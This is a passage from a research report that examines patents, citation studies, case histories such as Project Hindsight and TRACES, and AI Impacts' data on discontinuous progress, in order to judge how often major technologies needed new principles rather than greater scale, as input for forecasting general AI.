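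Patents were most likely to become hits when they had a conventional core and one or two unusual pairings, and least likely when their pairings were unusual throughout. Almost 9 percent of patents in the most successful group became hits, compared with the 5 percent expected, but this figure overstates the support for the theory because Kim and colleagues chose the cutoffs that gave the highest hit rate. For broad classes, those cutoffs left only 0.1 percent of patents in the most successful group. With simpler cutoffs, the group contained about 7 percent of patents and still had a higher hit rate than the others.

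The poor results for thoroughly unusual patents seem to conflict with those of Verhoeven and colleagues, who found that patents with more new pairs were more likely to be extreme successes. But the two teams define success differently, as well as novelty. A risky strategy can produce fewer inventions in the top 5 percent but more in the top 0.5 percent. There is some sign of this in Verhoeven and colleagues' results, where a new pair of categories raises the odds of reaching roughly the top 3 percent by only 10 percent, but the odds of extreme success by 32 percent. Transformative technologies are far rarer than even these extreme successes, so studies of the most extreme outcomes are probably more relevant to them.

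### Scientific papers show a similar pattern

Kim and colleagues took their method from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), in which Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues examined 17.9 million scientific papers. They treated each paper as a combination of the journals it cites. In a cardiology paper, two heart journals are a very common pairing, while a heart journal and a fluid mechanics journal are a rarer one.

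A paper that cites 20 different journals has 190 journal pairs. Uzzi and colleagues used the median score to measure how conventional the paper was overall. They used the 10th percentile, the score below which the most unusual tenth of the pairs fall, to measure its unusual side. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) describes this as a stable approximation of a paper's most unusual pairing, since a single odd reference can't determine the result.

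Papers with mostly conventional pairings and a few unusual ones did best. About 9 percent of them were in the top 5 percent by citations after eight years, nearly twice the expected rate. Uzzi and colleagues mention Charles Darwin as an older example, because he began *On the Origin of Species* with familiar facts about breeding animals before introducing natural selection.

In a follow-up study, Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) found that unusual pairings were becoming rarer, even though the number of possible pairings kept growing. This resembles the trend in American patents, where inventors increasingly combine closely related technologies. Weitzman's theory would also predict this finding if scientists can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, but the theory doesn't explain why they would increasingly choose conventional ones.

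A possible explanation is that novel work takes a long time to gain citations. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research papers published in 2001. They measured a paper's novelty by the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. Citations to the most novel papers varied more, as Fleming found for patents, and in the long run these papers were more likely to be among the top 1 percent by citations. But over the first few years they were less likely to be highly cited, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A scientist whose next grant depends on recent citations therefore has good reason to avoid such work.

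Because of this delay, the other studies may understate the advantage of novelty. Kim and colleagues counted citations for five years, Verhoeven and colleagues for seven, and Uzzi and colleagues for eight. If patents behave like papers, these periods were too short to capture some of the most novel successes.

Novel papers influence inventors as well as other scientists. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) finds that patents are more likely to cite novel biomedical papers than comparable papers that aren't novel.

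Feng Shi and James Evans built a model that predicts which topics, and which cited journals, are likely to appear together in future work (*Surprising Combinations of Research Contents and Contexts Are Related to Impact and Emerge with Scientific Outsiders from Distant Disciplines*, 2023). They counted a paper or patent as surprising if the model gave its combination of topics or journals a low probability. Across tens of millions of papers and patents, the surprising ones were more likely to be in the top 10 percent by citations.

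Shi and Evans also found that the surprising work came most often from researchers in one field who solved a problem for an audience in a distant field, rather than from people with unusually broad backgrounds or from teams that mixed disciplines. This fits Arthur's account, in which inventors often borrow a new principle from another field.

### Finding breakthroughs by their wording

These measures all depend on categories people devised, whether technology codes or journals. Kelly and colleagues instead compared the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that an important patent should be worded differently from earlier patents and similarly to later ones.

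Kelly and colleagues first gave each word a weight, which is high if the word is frequent in a patent but rare in earlier ones. When Nikola Tesla patented an electric motor in 1888, hardly any earlier patent had used the phrase "alternating current". An ordinary word-weighting method would give the phrase a low weight because thousands of later patents use it. They count only its use before 1888, so it gets a high weight.

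They then scored the similarity of each pair of patents from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. A patent's importance is its total similarity to patents from the following years, divided by its total similarity to patents from the previous five. A patent with totals of 80 and 40 scores 2, while one that resembles earlier and later patents equally scores 1. Kelly and colleagues contrast Tesla's motor with a 1990 General Motors ignition system, which also used alternating current but belonged to a technology that was mainstream by then.

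Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent is a clear example of the pattern. No patent from the previous five years closely resembled it, but sixteen from the next five years did, all for improvements to sewing machines.

To test the text measure, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 historically significant patents and ranked them against all the others. The significant patents averaged the 74th percentile, compared with the 50th expected by chance. When ranked by citations, they averaged only the 54th, mostly because citations are missing for the older ones. After Kelly and colleagues adjusted for the average score in each year, the gap nearly closed, with the text measure at the 78th percentile and citations at the 75th.

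Both measures therefore identify famous inventions to some extent, but neither reliably ranks them near the top. The text measure ranks the patents for pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth. It can also overstate a patent's influence when a surge of patenting follows in the same field, because the patent will resemble many later ones. Newer language models may help with some of these problems. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) finds that they match people's judgments of patent similarity much better than traditional word-weighting methods do.

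Kelly and colleagues call the top 10 percent of patents breakthroughs and find that they came in three waves: 1870 to 1880, 1920 to 1935, and 1985 onward. The second wave overlaps with the rise in new combinations that Hartog and colleagues found, which makes it less likely that either result comes only from how the patent office assigned codes.

An invention can count as "influential" in these studies with far less impact than a "transformative" technology has. The top 10 percent of nine million patents is about 900,000 inventions. Even the five-standard-deviation successes in the study by Verhoeven and colleagues number 18,229 in little more than two decades, far more than the number of technologies on the scale of electricity that emerged in that time. These studies can show forecasters how the odds change as inventions become more influential, but extending that trend to the few technologies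 that changed a whole economy is a guess.

### The disruption index

Another measure, the disruption index (or CD index), is meant to distinguish work that replaces what came before from work that extends it. A paper may have made older work unnecessary if later papers cite it but not its references, and it probably extended that work if they cite both.

Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, at least one of its references, or both. Five cite only the paper, two cite both, and three cite only the references. The index is the first number minus the second, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. It ranges from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites only the original paper.

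In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk score two Nobel-winning papers for disruptiveness. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which gave scientists a practical way to calculate how electrons behave in materials, scores −0.22. Both were highly influential, so a paper can change a field without displacing earlier work.

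Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years. They found that the average fell by more than 90 percent for papers in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same. These figures suggest that as the number of scientists and inventors grew, most of the additional work extended existing ideas.

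*Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba and colleagues, challenged this result. Its objection concerns papers and patents for which the database lists no references. Suppose the database had lost the reference list of the paper in the example above. The two later papers that cited both the paper and its references would appear to cite only the paper, and the three that cited only its references would drop out of the calculation. The index would become (7 − 0) / 7 = 1, the highest possible score, although the paper itself had not changed.

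Holst and colleagues found many entries with no recorded references, which a plotting error had hidden from the published charts. Most of the original documents they checked did contain references. Entries without recorded references became a smaller share of the data over time, and Holst and colleagues argue that this accounts for the reported decline. Randomly rearranging the citations produced a similar decline, as long as these entries stayed in the data.

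Park, Leahey and Funk report in their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), that disruptiveness still falls significantly when they exclude entries without references. It also falls in the statistical model that Holst and colleagues designed to account for these entries. They add that their critics used a database with nearly three times as many such entries as the original, and included types of documents that often have poor records.

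Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argue in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (2024) that the growing length of reference lists also distorts the index. If two of the five authors in the original example who cited only the new paper had also cited one of its references to be thorough, the index would have fallen from 0.3 to (3 − 4) / 10 = −0.1, even though nobody's opinion of the paper had changed. Park and colleagues tried to adjust for changing citation habits in their original study, but it is hard to know whether such adjustments remove the whole effect.

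The reply makes it hard to attribute the decline entirely to missing data. But a "statistically significant" decline can be much smaller than one of more than 90 percent, and its size evidently depends on which records researchers include and how they treat longer reference lists. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating how rare breakthroughs have become.

### Detecting a new principle

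Forecasters of general AI want to know how often an important technology needed a new principle. Most of these measures can't show this, because they score combinations of things that already have a label.

The z-score even rates some of the most original inventions as conventional. If the newest of the 41 patents covers an entirely new technology, it might join the popular code A with a code that has never appeared before. Random shuffling would put the two codes together on an average of 20 × 1 / 41 = 0.49 patents, but they appear together on one. The z-score is about +1, so the pairing counts as slightly conventional. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a new code must mark an extreme form of novelty and that their score doesn't capture it.

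The measures can work better when an inventor borrows a principle from another field, because the patent or paper may then have an unusual pair of codes or citations. For example, the Harvard researchers who created the oncomouse were the first to use genetic engineering, an existing technique, to alter an animal for cancer research. In Arthur's terms, this could count as a principle new to the purpose, and it shows up clearly in the patent's codes.

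Novelty in scientific origins comes closest to Arthur's idea of capturing new phenomena. Patents that draw on a scientific field for the first time in their category make up 1.7 percent of all patents but 12 percent of the extreme successes, which suggests that new connections to science matter more for influential inventions than for ordinary ones. But a patent can cite a scientific field new to its category for a minor reason, such as a measurement technique, or depend on a new phenomenon from a field that its category has cited for decades.

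The text measure doesn't rely on existing categories, so it could pick up a new principle through new words, as it did with "alternating current". It would also pick up a new combination described in new words. Kelly and colleagues designed it to find important patents, and it doesn't show what made them new.

The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, illustrates the difficulty. Its patent scores on all three indicators that Verhoeven and colleagues use, with 8 new pairs of categories out of 28, and Kelly and colleagues rank it in the top 1 percent. These scores are compatible with both Arthur's view that the method was radically novel and Mullis's remark that every step had been done already. Choosing between the two views requires knowing what biologists could already do in the early 1980s and what Mullis thought of that they hadn't.

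## What case histories show about major technologies

Case histories can describe what people already knew before an invention, which patents and citations mostly leave out. In the 1960s and 1970s, three groups of American researchers tried to write such histories systematically. They chose important technologies, traced each one back to the work it depended on, and counted how much of that work was basic science, meaning research done to understand something rather than to make something.

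Counting basic science isn't quite the same as counting conceptual breakthroughs. Scientists often discover the phenomena that Arthur thinks new technologies need, but an engineer may use century-old physics or find a new principle without help from science. The counts are still relevant because a government can order engineering work in a way it can't order a discovery.

### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research between 1945 and 1963, and its managers wanted to know what they had gained from it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) examines 20 weapons and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a cargo plane and a navigation satellite. Officials chose systems that represented the main types of equipment and, where possible, had a predecessor that did roughly the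 same job. They didn't try to pick systems that seemed likely to contain a lot of new technology.

Teams of scientists and engineers spent about three months on each system, looking for anything its predecessor had lacked. They asked the engineers who had used each new item where it came from, then asked that source the same question, until they reached whoever had the original idea. They called each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, an "event". They documented 710 events and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

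The teams classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who oversaw the project, reported in the journal *Science* in 1967 that only 0.3 percent of the events, or about two, came from undirected science, in which researchers follow their own curiosity.

Another of the project's results is closer to a count of new principles. The teams found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way to reach a goal. These were the transistor and related electronic devices, and the thermal battery, which stays inactive until heat melts the salts inside it. Most of the other scientific work explained materials and processes already in use, which helped engineers make improvements.

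Those improvements usually came from many small contributions. A lighter howitzer with about 40 percent more range needed only five to seven events, including a better way to make steel. The Mark 56 naval mine, which improved on an older mine, needed more than a hundred. The Polaris A-1, a nuclear missile that submarines could launch underwater, gave the US Navy an important new capability with surprisingly little new technology. Its launch system came mainly from pre-1945 methods of launching torpedoes, and part of its protection against shock came from the gear that stops landing aircraft.

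The project also found that engineers were too optimistic about how much they already knew. Development of the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo plane began after assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand, but in all three cases it wasn't. About 41 percent of the events behind the Lance happened after its development had started. The engineers had extrapolated from experience, and the more advanced the system, the further they had to extrapolate. They rarely needed a fundamentally new approach, but they did need dozens of inventions they hadn't expected. Someone could therefore be right that a new technology needs no fundamentally new approach and still badly underestimate how much invention it will take.

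### Why TRACES reached the opposite conclusion

Hindsight's results were unwelcome at the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much of the country's undirected research, and the agency commissioned its own study from a research institute in Chicago. That study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers five innovations "of major importance": the birth control pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation. Ferrites are ceramic magnets that early computers used for memory, and matrix isolation traps short-lived molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them.

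The researchers concluded that all five innovations originated in "nonmission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge and not for a particular use. About 70 percent of the key events they traced were nonmission research. The history of ferrites, for example, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through work on telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with computer memories in the early 1950s.

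The usual explanation for the disagreement is that Hindsight didn't look back far enough. Its teams generally ignored technological work from before 1945 and scientific work from before 1935, while the TRACES researchers went back to the 1850s. Sherwin and Isenson accepted part of this criticism in advance. They wrote that their results didn't challenge the value of undirected science over 50 years or more, and that such science seemed to reach engineers mainly through textbooks, handbooks and well-established theories.

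The TRACES figures allow an estimate of how much the look-back period matters. Twenty years before the innovations appeared, scientists had finished about 70 percent of the nonmission research but only 38 percent of the research with a practical mission. If 70 of 100 events were nonmission and the other 30 are treated as mission research, a study limited to the last 20 years would miss 49 of the nonmission events and about 11 of the others. Nonmission research would then account for 21 of the remaining 40 events, or a little over half, down from 70 percent.

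A shorter look-back period would therefore have reduced the share of nonmission research from 70 to about 53 percent, still far above Hindsight's 0.3 percent. The rest of the gap must come mostly from the choice of cases and how the researchers classified events.

Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore compare the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). They point out that Hindsight examined improvements to existing types of military equipment, while TRACES examined new civilian technologies and counted only work done before each one appeared. The TRACES teams also had more freedom to decide what counted as nonmission research. Hindsight classed developing a new material for a device as technology, but a TRACES team could have classed similar work as nonmission. Each agency also had an interest in its study's conclusion.

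Hindsight's teams searched only for knowledge that a system's predecessor had lacked, so they missed anything old enough to be in both systems, however important it was. This weakens Pirtle and Moore's defense of the study's 20-year limit. They note that events became rarer toward the early end of the period, which suggests that the limit didn't exclude many earlier ones.

The two studies are compatible if new kinds of technology draw heavily on earlier science while later improvements come mostly from engineering. Which study is more relevant depends on whether general AI will be an improved version of today's systems or a new kind of technology, and we can't predict that from either study.

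### Heart and lung medicine

The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the third study in *Science* in 1976. They asked other physicians to name the advances in heart and lung medicine that had helped patients most, then had specialists vote on a list of ten. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, an article on how to judge the benefits of animal research, reports that they linked about 2,500 publications to these advances. They selected 529 key articles from that literature.

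Comroe and Dripps classed 62 percent of the key articles as basic research. They also found that 41 percent of the articles reported work that had no clinical purpose at the time. The first figure is higher because they counted any research into underlying mechanisms as basic, even if the researchers were trying to cure a disease. The 41 percent is therefore the better measure of how often medicine depended on discoveries that nobody was aiming for.

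Neither figure has held up well. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* quotes a later reassessment by Grant and colleagues, who called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Using a revised method based on publication records, they classed only 2 to 21 percent of the research as basic, down from 62 percent in the original. Their range is so wide that it hardly settles the matter, but a result that changes this much when other people repeat the exercise is a poor basis for a forecast.

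*The Sources of Invention* (1958), by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman, covers the histories of about 60 inventions, including the zipper, the ballpoint pen and the jet engine. The book mainly examines whether lone inventors or company laboratories were responsible, and it credits individuals with more than half of the inventions. These totals don't show how many inventions recombined known techniques, because both lone inventors and laboratories can recombine known parts or discover new principles.

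### Four technologies taken apart

None of these studies sorted its cases by what was new in them, so the table does this for a few technologies that clearly changed the world. For each one, it separates the parts that already existed, the principle that was new, and the contribution of scale.

| Technology | Known parts | New principle | Role of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine (Thomas Newcomen, 1712) | Boilers, pumps, pistons, cylinders and rocking beams | Condensing steam under a piston so that air pressure pushes it down, which Denis Papin had already shown in a small model | Small at first, large in the nineteenth century |
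| Aeroplane (Wright brothers, 1903) | Gasoline engines, gliders, fixed wings, propellers and bicycle chains | Possibly the method of control, since the idea of fixed-wing flight was a century old | Small for the first flight, large for air travel |
| Transistor (Bell Labs, 1947) | Germanium crystals and metal contacts like those in radar detectors | Using a small current to control a larger one inside a solid | None in the first device, enormous in computer chips |
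| Nuclear weapons (Manhattan Project, 1945) | Gun barrels, conventional explosives, electronics and chemical plants | Releasing energy through a chain reaction of splitting nuclei | Essential from the beginning |

**The steam engine.** Newcomen's engine pumped water out of coal mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Scientists had learned only in the previous century that air exerts pressure, and Papin had moved a piston with condensing steam in about 1690. Historians disagree about whether Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, knew of Papin's work and turned its principle into a working machine, or rediscovered the principle himself.

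The answer also depends on which engine one means, since Watt's more famous engine was an improvement on Newcomen's. Economic historians estimate that steam had little effect on British productivity until about 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's engine. By then engineers had added Watt's condenser and high-pressure boilers, and factories had installed thousands of engines. Steam power began with a new principle, but it took generations of refinement, new components and wider use to transform the economy.

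The English engineer George Cayley proposed around 1799 that a flying machine should have fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. By 1900 others had built gliders and light engines, but they still lacked a good way to balance and steer an aircraft. The Wright brothers solved this by twisting the wings and coordinating the twist with a rudder.

The Wright brothers' rival Samuel Langley relied more on enlarging a design that worked. In 1896 his unmanned, steam-powered model flew for more than half a mile. His full-size version had a gasoline engine with more than four times the power of the Wrights', but it fell into the Potomac River twice in 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Enlarging an aircraft is difficult partly because weight grows faster than wing area. An exact copy four times as long has 16 times the wing area but 64 times the weight, so each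 square foot of wing must carry four times as much. Langley's machine also lacked adequate controls. Historians still disagree about whether its weak structure or its launching gear caused the crashes.

They also disagree about how original the Wrights' solution was, since the British inventor Matthew Boulton had patented a form of lateral control in 1868. People who think of the aeroplane as a fixed wing with an engine will classify it as a combination of known techniques, but those who think controlled flight was the real achievement may see a new principle in it.

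John Bardeen and Walter Brattain invented the transistor at AT&T's Bell Labs when they pressed two metal contacts onto a piece of germanium and found that a small signal at one could control a larger current at the other. Vacuum tubes already amplified signals, but they were bulky, hot and fragile. The invention depended on purer crystals from wartime radar research and on the quantum theory of solids. According to Hindsight's final report, people looking for a smaller amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics.

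The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a solid-state amplifier in the 1920s, though historians disagree about whether he ever got one to work. His design used an electric field to control the current, and Bell Labs was trying to do the same when Bardeen and Brattain found a different effect. The idea of a solid amplifier was therefore old, but the effect that made their 1947 device work was new. Scale became important later, when manufacturers learned to put many transistors on one chip, eventually billions. The 1947 device was useless as a computer, but without it or something like it, manufacturers would have had nothing to miniaturize.

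**Nuclear weapons.** In 1935 nobody could have built an atomic bomb on any budget, because nobody knew that uranium nuclei could split. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. By 1942 the project mainly lacked enriched uranium, plutonium and the factories to make them. The simpler of the two bomb designs fired one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel. The other used conventional explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, an element first made only a few years earlier.

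The first atomic bomb required both new physics and a large industrial effort, and people disagree about which deserves the credit. The Hindsight researchers thought the bomb would be an exception to their finding that advances come from many small contributions, because a few discoveries by Einstein, Fermi and other physicists seemed to account for it. But more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, while about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

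By Arthur's test, the transistor and nuclear weapons each needed a principle that was new to their purpose. Newcomen's engine probably did too, and the aeroplane is debatable. That is at least two of the four, whereas less than 1 percent of patents introduce a new technology code. The comparison is very rough, because a new principle isn't the same as a new code and four famous examples aren't a representative sample. But it suggests that forecasters shouldn't apply the figure for ordinary patents to technologies this important.

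### Patterns around major advances

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to help forecast AI, has examined a larger set of cases. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) describes four patterns he noticed in that work.

The first version of a new technology is almost always bad. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message as long as a couple of tweets, and it failed after three weeks. Korzekwa attributes this to inventors giving up everything else to reach a milestone. For instance, designers trying to get a First World War bomber across the ocean needed range, so they could sacrifice its ability to carry bombs.

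Progress then tends to speed up, partly because the first version leaves many easy improvements for others to make. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic, while steamships took about 50. Korzekwa mentions computer hardware as an obvious counterexample, since its progress stayed remarkably smooth even when the underlying technology changed.

Major advances also tend to follow a period of less famous progress. Before the laser, for example, engineers had developed powerful electric lamps and the argon flash, which uses an explosion to produce an intense burst of light. Korzekwa considers this pattern less reliable and suggests it may simply reflect that technology in general was accelerating during the centuries he studied.

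Finally, experts disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to be viable, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail. If this pattern holds, disagreement among today's experts about whether known methods can produce general AI is weak evidence for either side, because we would expect them to disagree whether success was near or far off.

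Korzekwa says he searched for some counterexamples to these patterns but did no serious statistical analysis, and he put the chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong at roughly 50 percent. Most of his cases came from a crowdsourced list of possible sudden jumps in performance, and the selection favored technologies with a clear measure of progress. He also expects AI to depart from the typical case in some ways.

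The four technologies above fit the first pattern only partly. The Wrights' longest flight on their first successful day lasted less than a minute, and early transistors were unreliable. But Newcomen's engine was useful almost immediately, even though it burned a great deal of coal, because it ran where coal was cheap. Korzekwa names the atomic bomb as an exception, since its builders designed it from the start as a practical weapon. Newcomen's engine would fit the pattern if Papin's model counted as the first steam engine, but a pattern that allows this much choice about what counts as "first" is hard to refute.

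If a conceptual breakthrough in AI followed the first two patterns, it would probably appear in a system that performed worse than the best existing ones and then improved quickly. Observers who watched only the leading systems might miss it at first.

### Problems with learning from famous cases

A forecaster can study successes to learn how transformative technologies came about, but also needs failures to estimate how often people who expected a known method to reach a goal were right. Engineers spent more than three decades building larger and better airships before aeroplanes took over long-distance air travel. A list of transformative technologies includes the aeroplane but not the airship, so it omits a case in which people enlarged a known design and never reached the goal. Hindsight has the same gap because its teams examined only research that somebody had used.

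Researchers who choose famous cases will probably also include too many dramatic inventions and too few inconspicuous recombinations of existing technology. The Wright brothers' flight is a natural choice for a case study because it has a date, a place and a photograph. The shipping container transformed world trade using steel boxes, cranes and trucks, but few people could name anyone responsible for it.

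The stories also tend to emphasize single moments of insight. Many accounts of penicillin center on Alexander Fleming and his moldy dish, but Korzekwa notes that Fleming insisted the drug was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection anyway. The US government's official account of the atomic bomb, published in August 1945, concentrated on physics partly because much of the chemistry and engineering was still secret. Readers came away thinking that physicists had done most of the work. Even Hindsight's careful method could encourage such stories, because the team stopped following each trail when it found a person who had the original idea.

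The hardest problem to remove, which the turbojet illustrated, is that researchers have to decide how finely to describe an invention. Hindsight's teams gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted no more than a better way to weld aluminum. They argued that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer if the other components were large and leaky. According to Pirtle and Moore, Kreilkamp, a philosopher at the National Science Foundation, objected that equal weighting hides how large a change the transistor made.

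The choice of weights greatly affects the totals. About 64 of the 710 events were scientific. If the transistor were one of them and counted as much as a hundred ordinary events, science's share would rise from 9 to 20 percent. If it counted as much as a thousand, the share would be 62 percent. The history doesn't establish which weight is correct. Researchers could at least choose the weights and the level of description before looking at the cases, and have several people classify each case independently to see how often they agree.

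## Sudden jumps in performance and what caused them

Performance records seem a more objective way to spot breakthroughs than case histories. If a new bridge is nearly twice as long as any earlier one, anyone who graphs bridge lengths will see the jump. AI forecasters call such a jump a discontinuity, meaning a single advance that would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress.

Forecasters link jumps to breakthroughs with an argument that AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls "one algorithm". If intelligence depends on a simple idea, researchers will find it in a few steps, or perhaps one, and each should bring a huge improvement. If they already have the idea, progress depends mostly on getting enough hardware to run it, and would usually be smoother. AI Impacts considers the argument weak because people have invented many simple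 things, yet jumps have been rare.

Even if the argument holds, counting past jumps in performance is an unreliable way to count past breakthroughs. A shipbuilder with enough money can build a ship five times heavier than any other without a new idea, and a new principle may first appear in a device that works so poorly that it breaks no records for years.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. (The group's summary gives the number as both 37 and 38.) For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been improving and how many years the new progress would have taken at that rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed.

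The data on superconductors provide a simple example. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The first one, found in 1911, worked up to about 4 kelvin. By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, a gain of 31 kelvin in 75 years, or 0.41 a year. In 1987 a new material reached 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took one, which put the record 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

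The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends on the kind of curve fitted to the earlier data. Between about the year 800 and 1942, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT, pound for pound, to 1.85 times its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. This jump equaled about 6,800 years of progress if explosives had been improving by a constant percentage each year, or 3.8 million years if they had been improving by a constant amount. AI Impacts used the 6,800-year figure.

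How far the steamship *Great Eastern* was ahead of past progress depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that steeper trend.

Because many trends are short or noisy, a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear departure from an established trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calls the jumps that pass this test "robust".

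### The ten largest jumps

Grace (2020) reports that ten events caused robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Five more caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. Another 48 events were ahead of the best-guess trend, but the trend was too unclear for the gap to mean much.

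Katja Grace leaves open whether jumps come more from "insights" than from "turning known cranks of progress". The table sorts the ten largest jumps by main cause. "Greater scale" includes greater range and spending. The sorting is this report's judgment, not AI Impacts', and is based largely on Grace's descriptions.

| Event | Record | Years of earlier progress | Main cause | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
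| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 | Greater scale | Colossal building in stone was itself new |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | 400 | Greater scale | Little doubt |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 | Greater scale | Electricity was new to transatlantic messages |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,300 | Greater scale | The cable was also better |
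| Paris Gun, 1918 | Highest altitude | 230 | Greater scale | Little doubt |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 350 | Greater scale | Flight was new to ocean crossings |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 | Greater scale | It relied on a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 6,800 | New principle | It also took enormous spending |
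| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | Greater scale | Rockets were new to ocean crossings |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | New component | It resembled a material from the year before |

By this count, two of the ten jumps came mainly from a new principle or component and eight from greater scale. If the telegraph, the aeroplane and the missile are instead treated as using principles new to ocean crossing, the number of jumps in the first group rises from two to five. As with the turbojet, the result depends on how one describes the technology.

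None of the ten jumps in performance came mainly from a new combination of known techniques, although about 60 percent of American patents contain one. Most of the machines included new combinations, but those don't seem to have caused the jumps.

Some jumps came from what people wanted to build. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent shells 25 miles high. Its shells carried a small payload, its barrels wore out quickly, and it could hit only a target the size of a city. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it was worth building. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and apparently no one built a larger ship for forty years. Korzekwa thinks many ship and building records happened mainly because someone had the means and the desire, while methods and materials hadn't changed much.

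Jumps can also come from gradual progress that crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes kept getting faster as their range increased, and by the time one could cross the ocean, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as a ship.

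The missile was even less likely to enter the record gradually. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so like a thrown ball it has to start fast enough to reach its target. Crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, and the fastest aeroplane crossing in the data at that time was under 300. The first missile to cross an ocean was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin, even if rocket engineers had improved their designs a little every year. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

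The size of a jump also depends on the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power relative to weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one robust jump of more than a century's progress. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because it was looking for trends with jumps. The researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for examples, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They collected around ninety suggestions and followed up the ones that looked promising and had usable data.

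Even in these trends, large robust jumps accounted for only 14 percent of total progress on average. An average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any given year. Grace still concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought.

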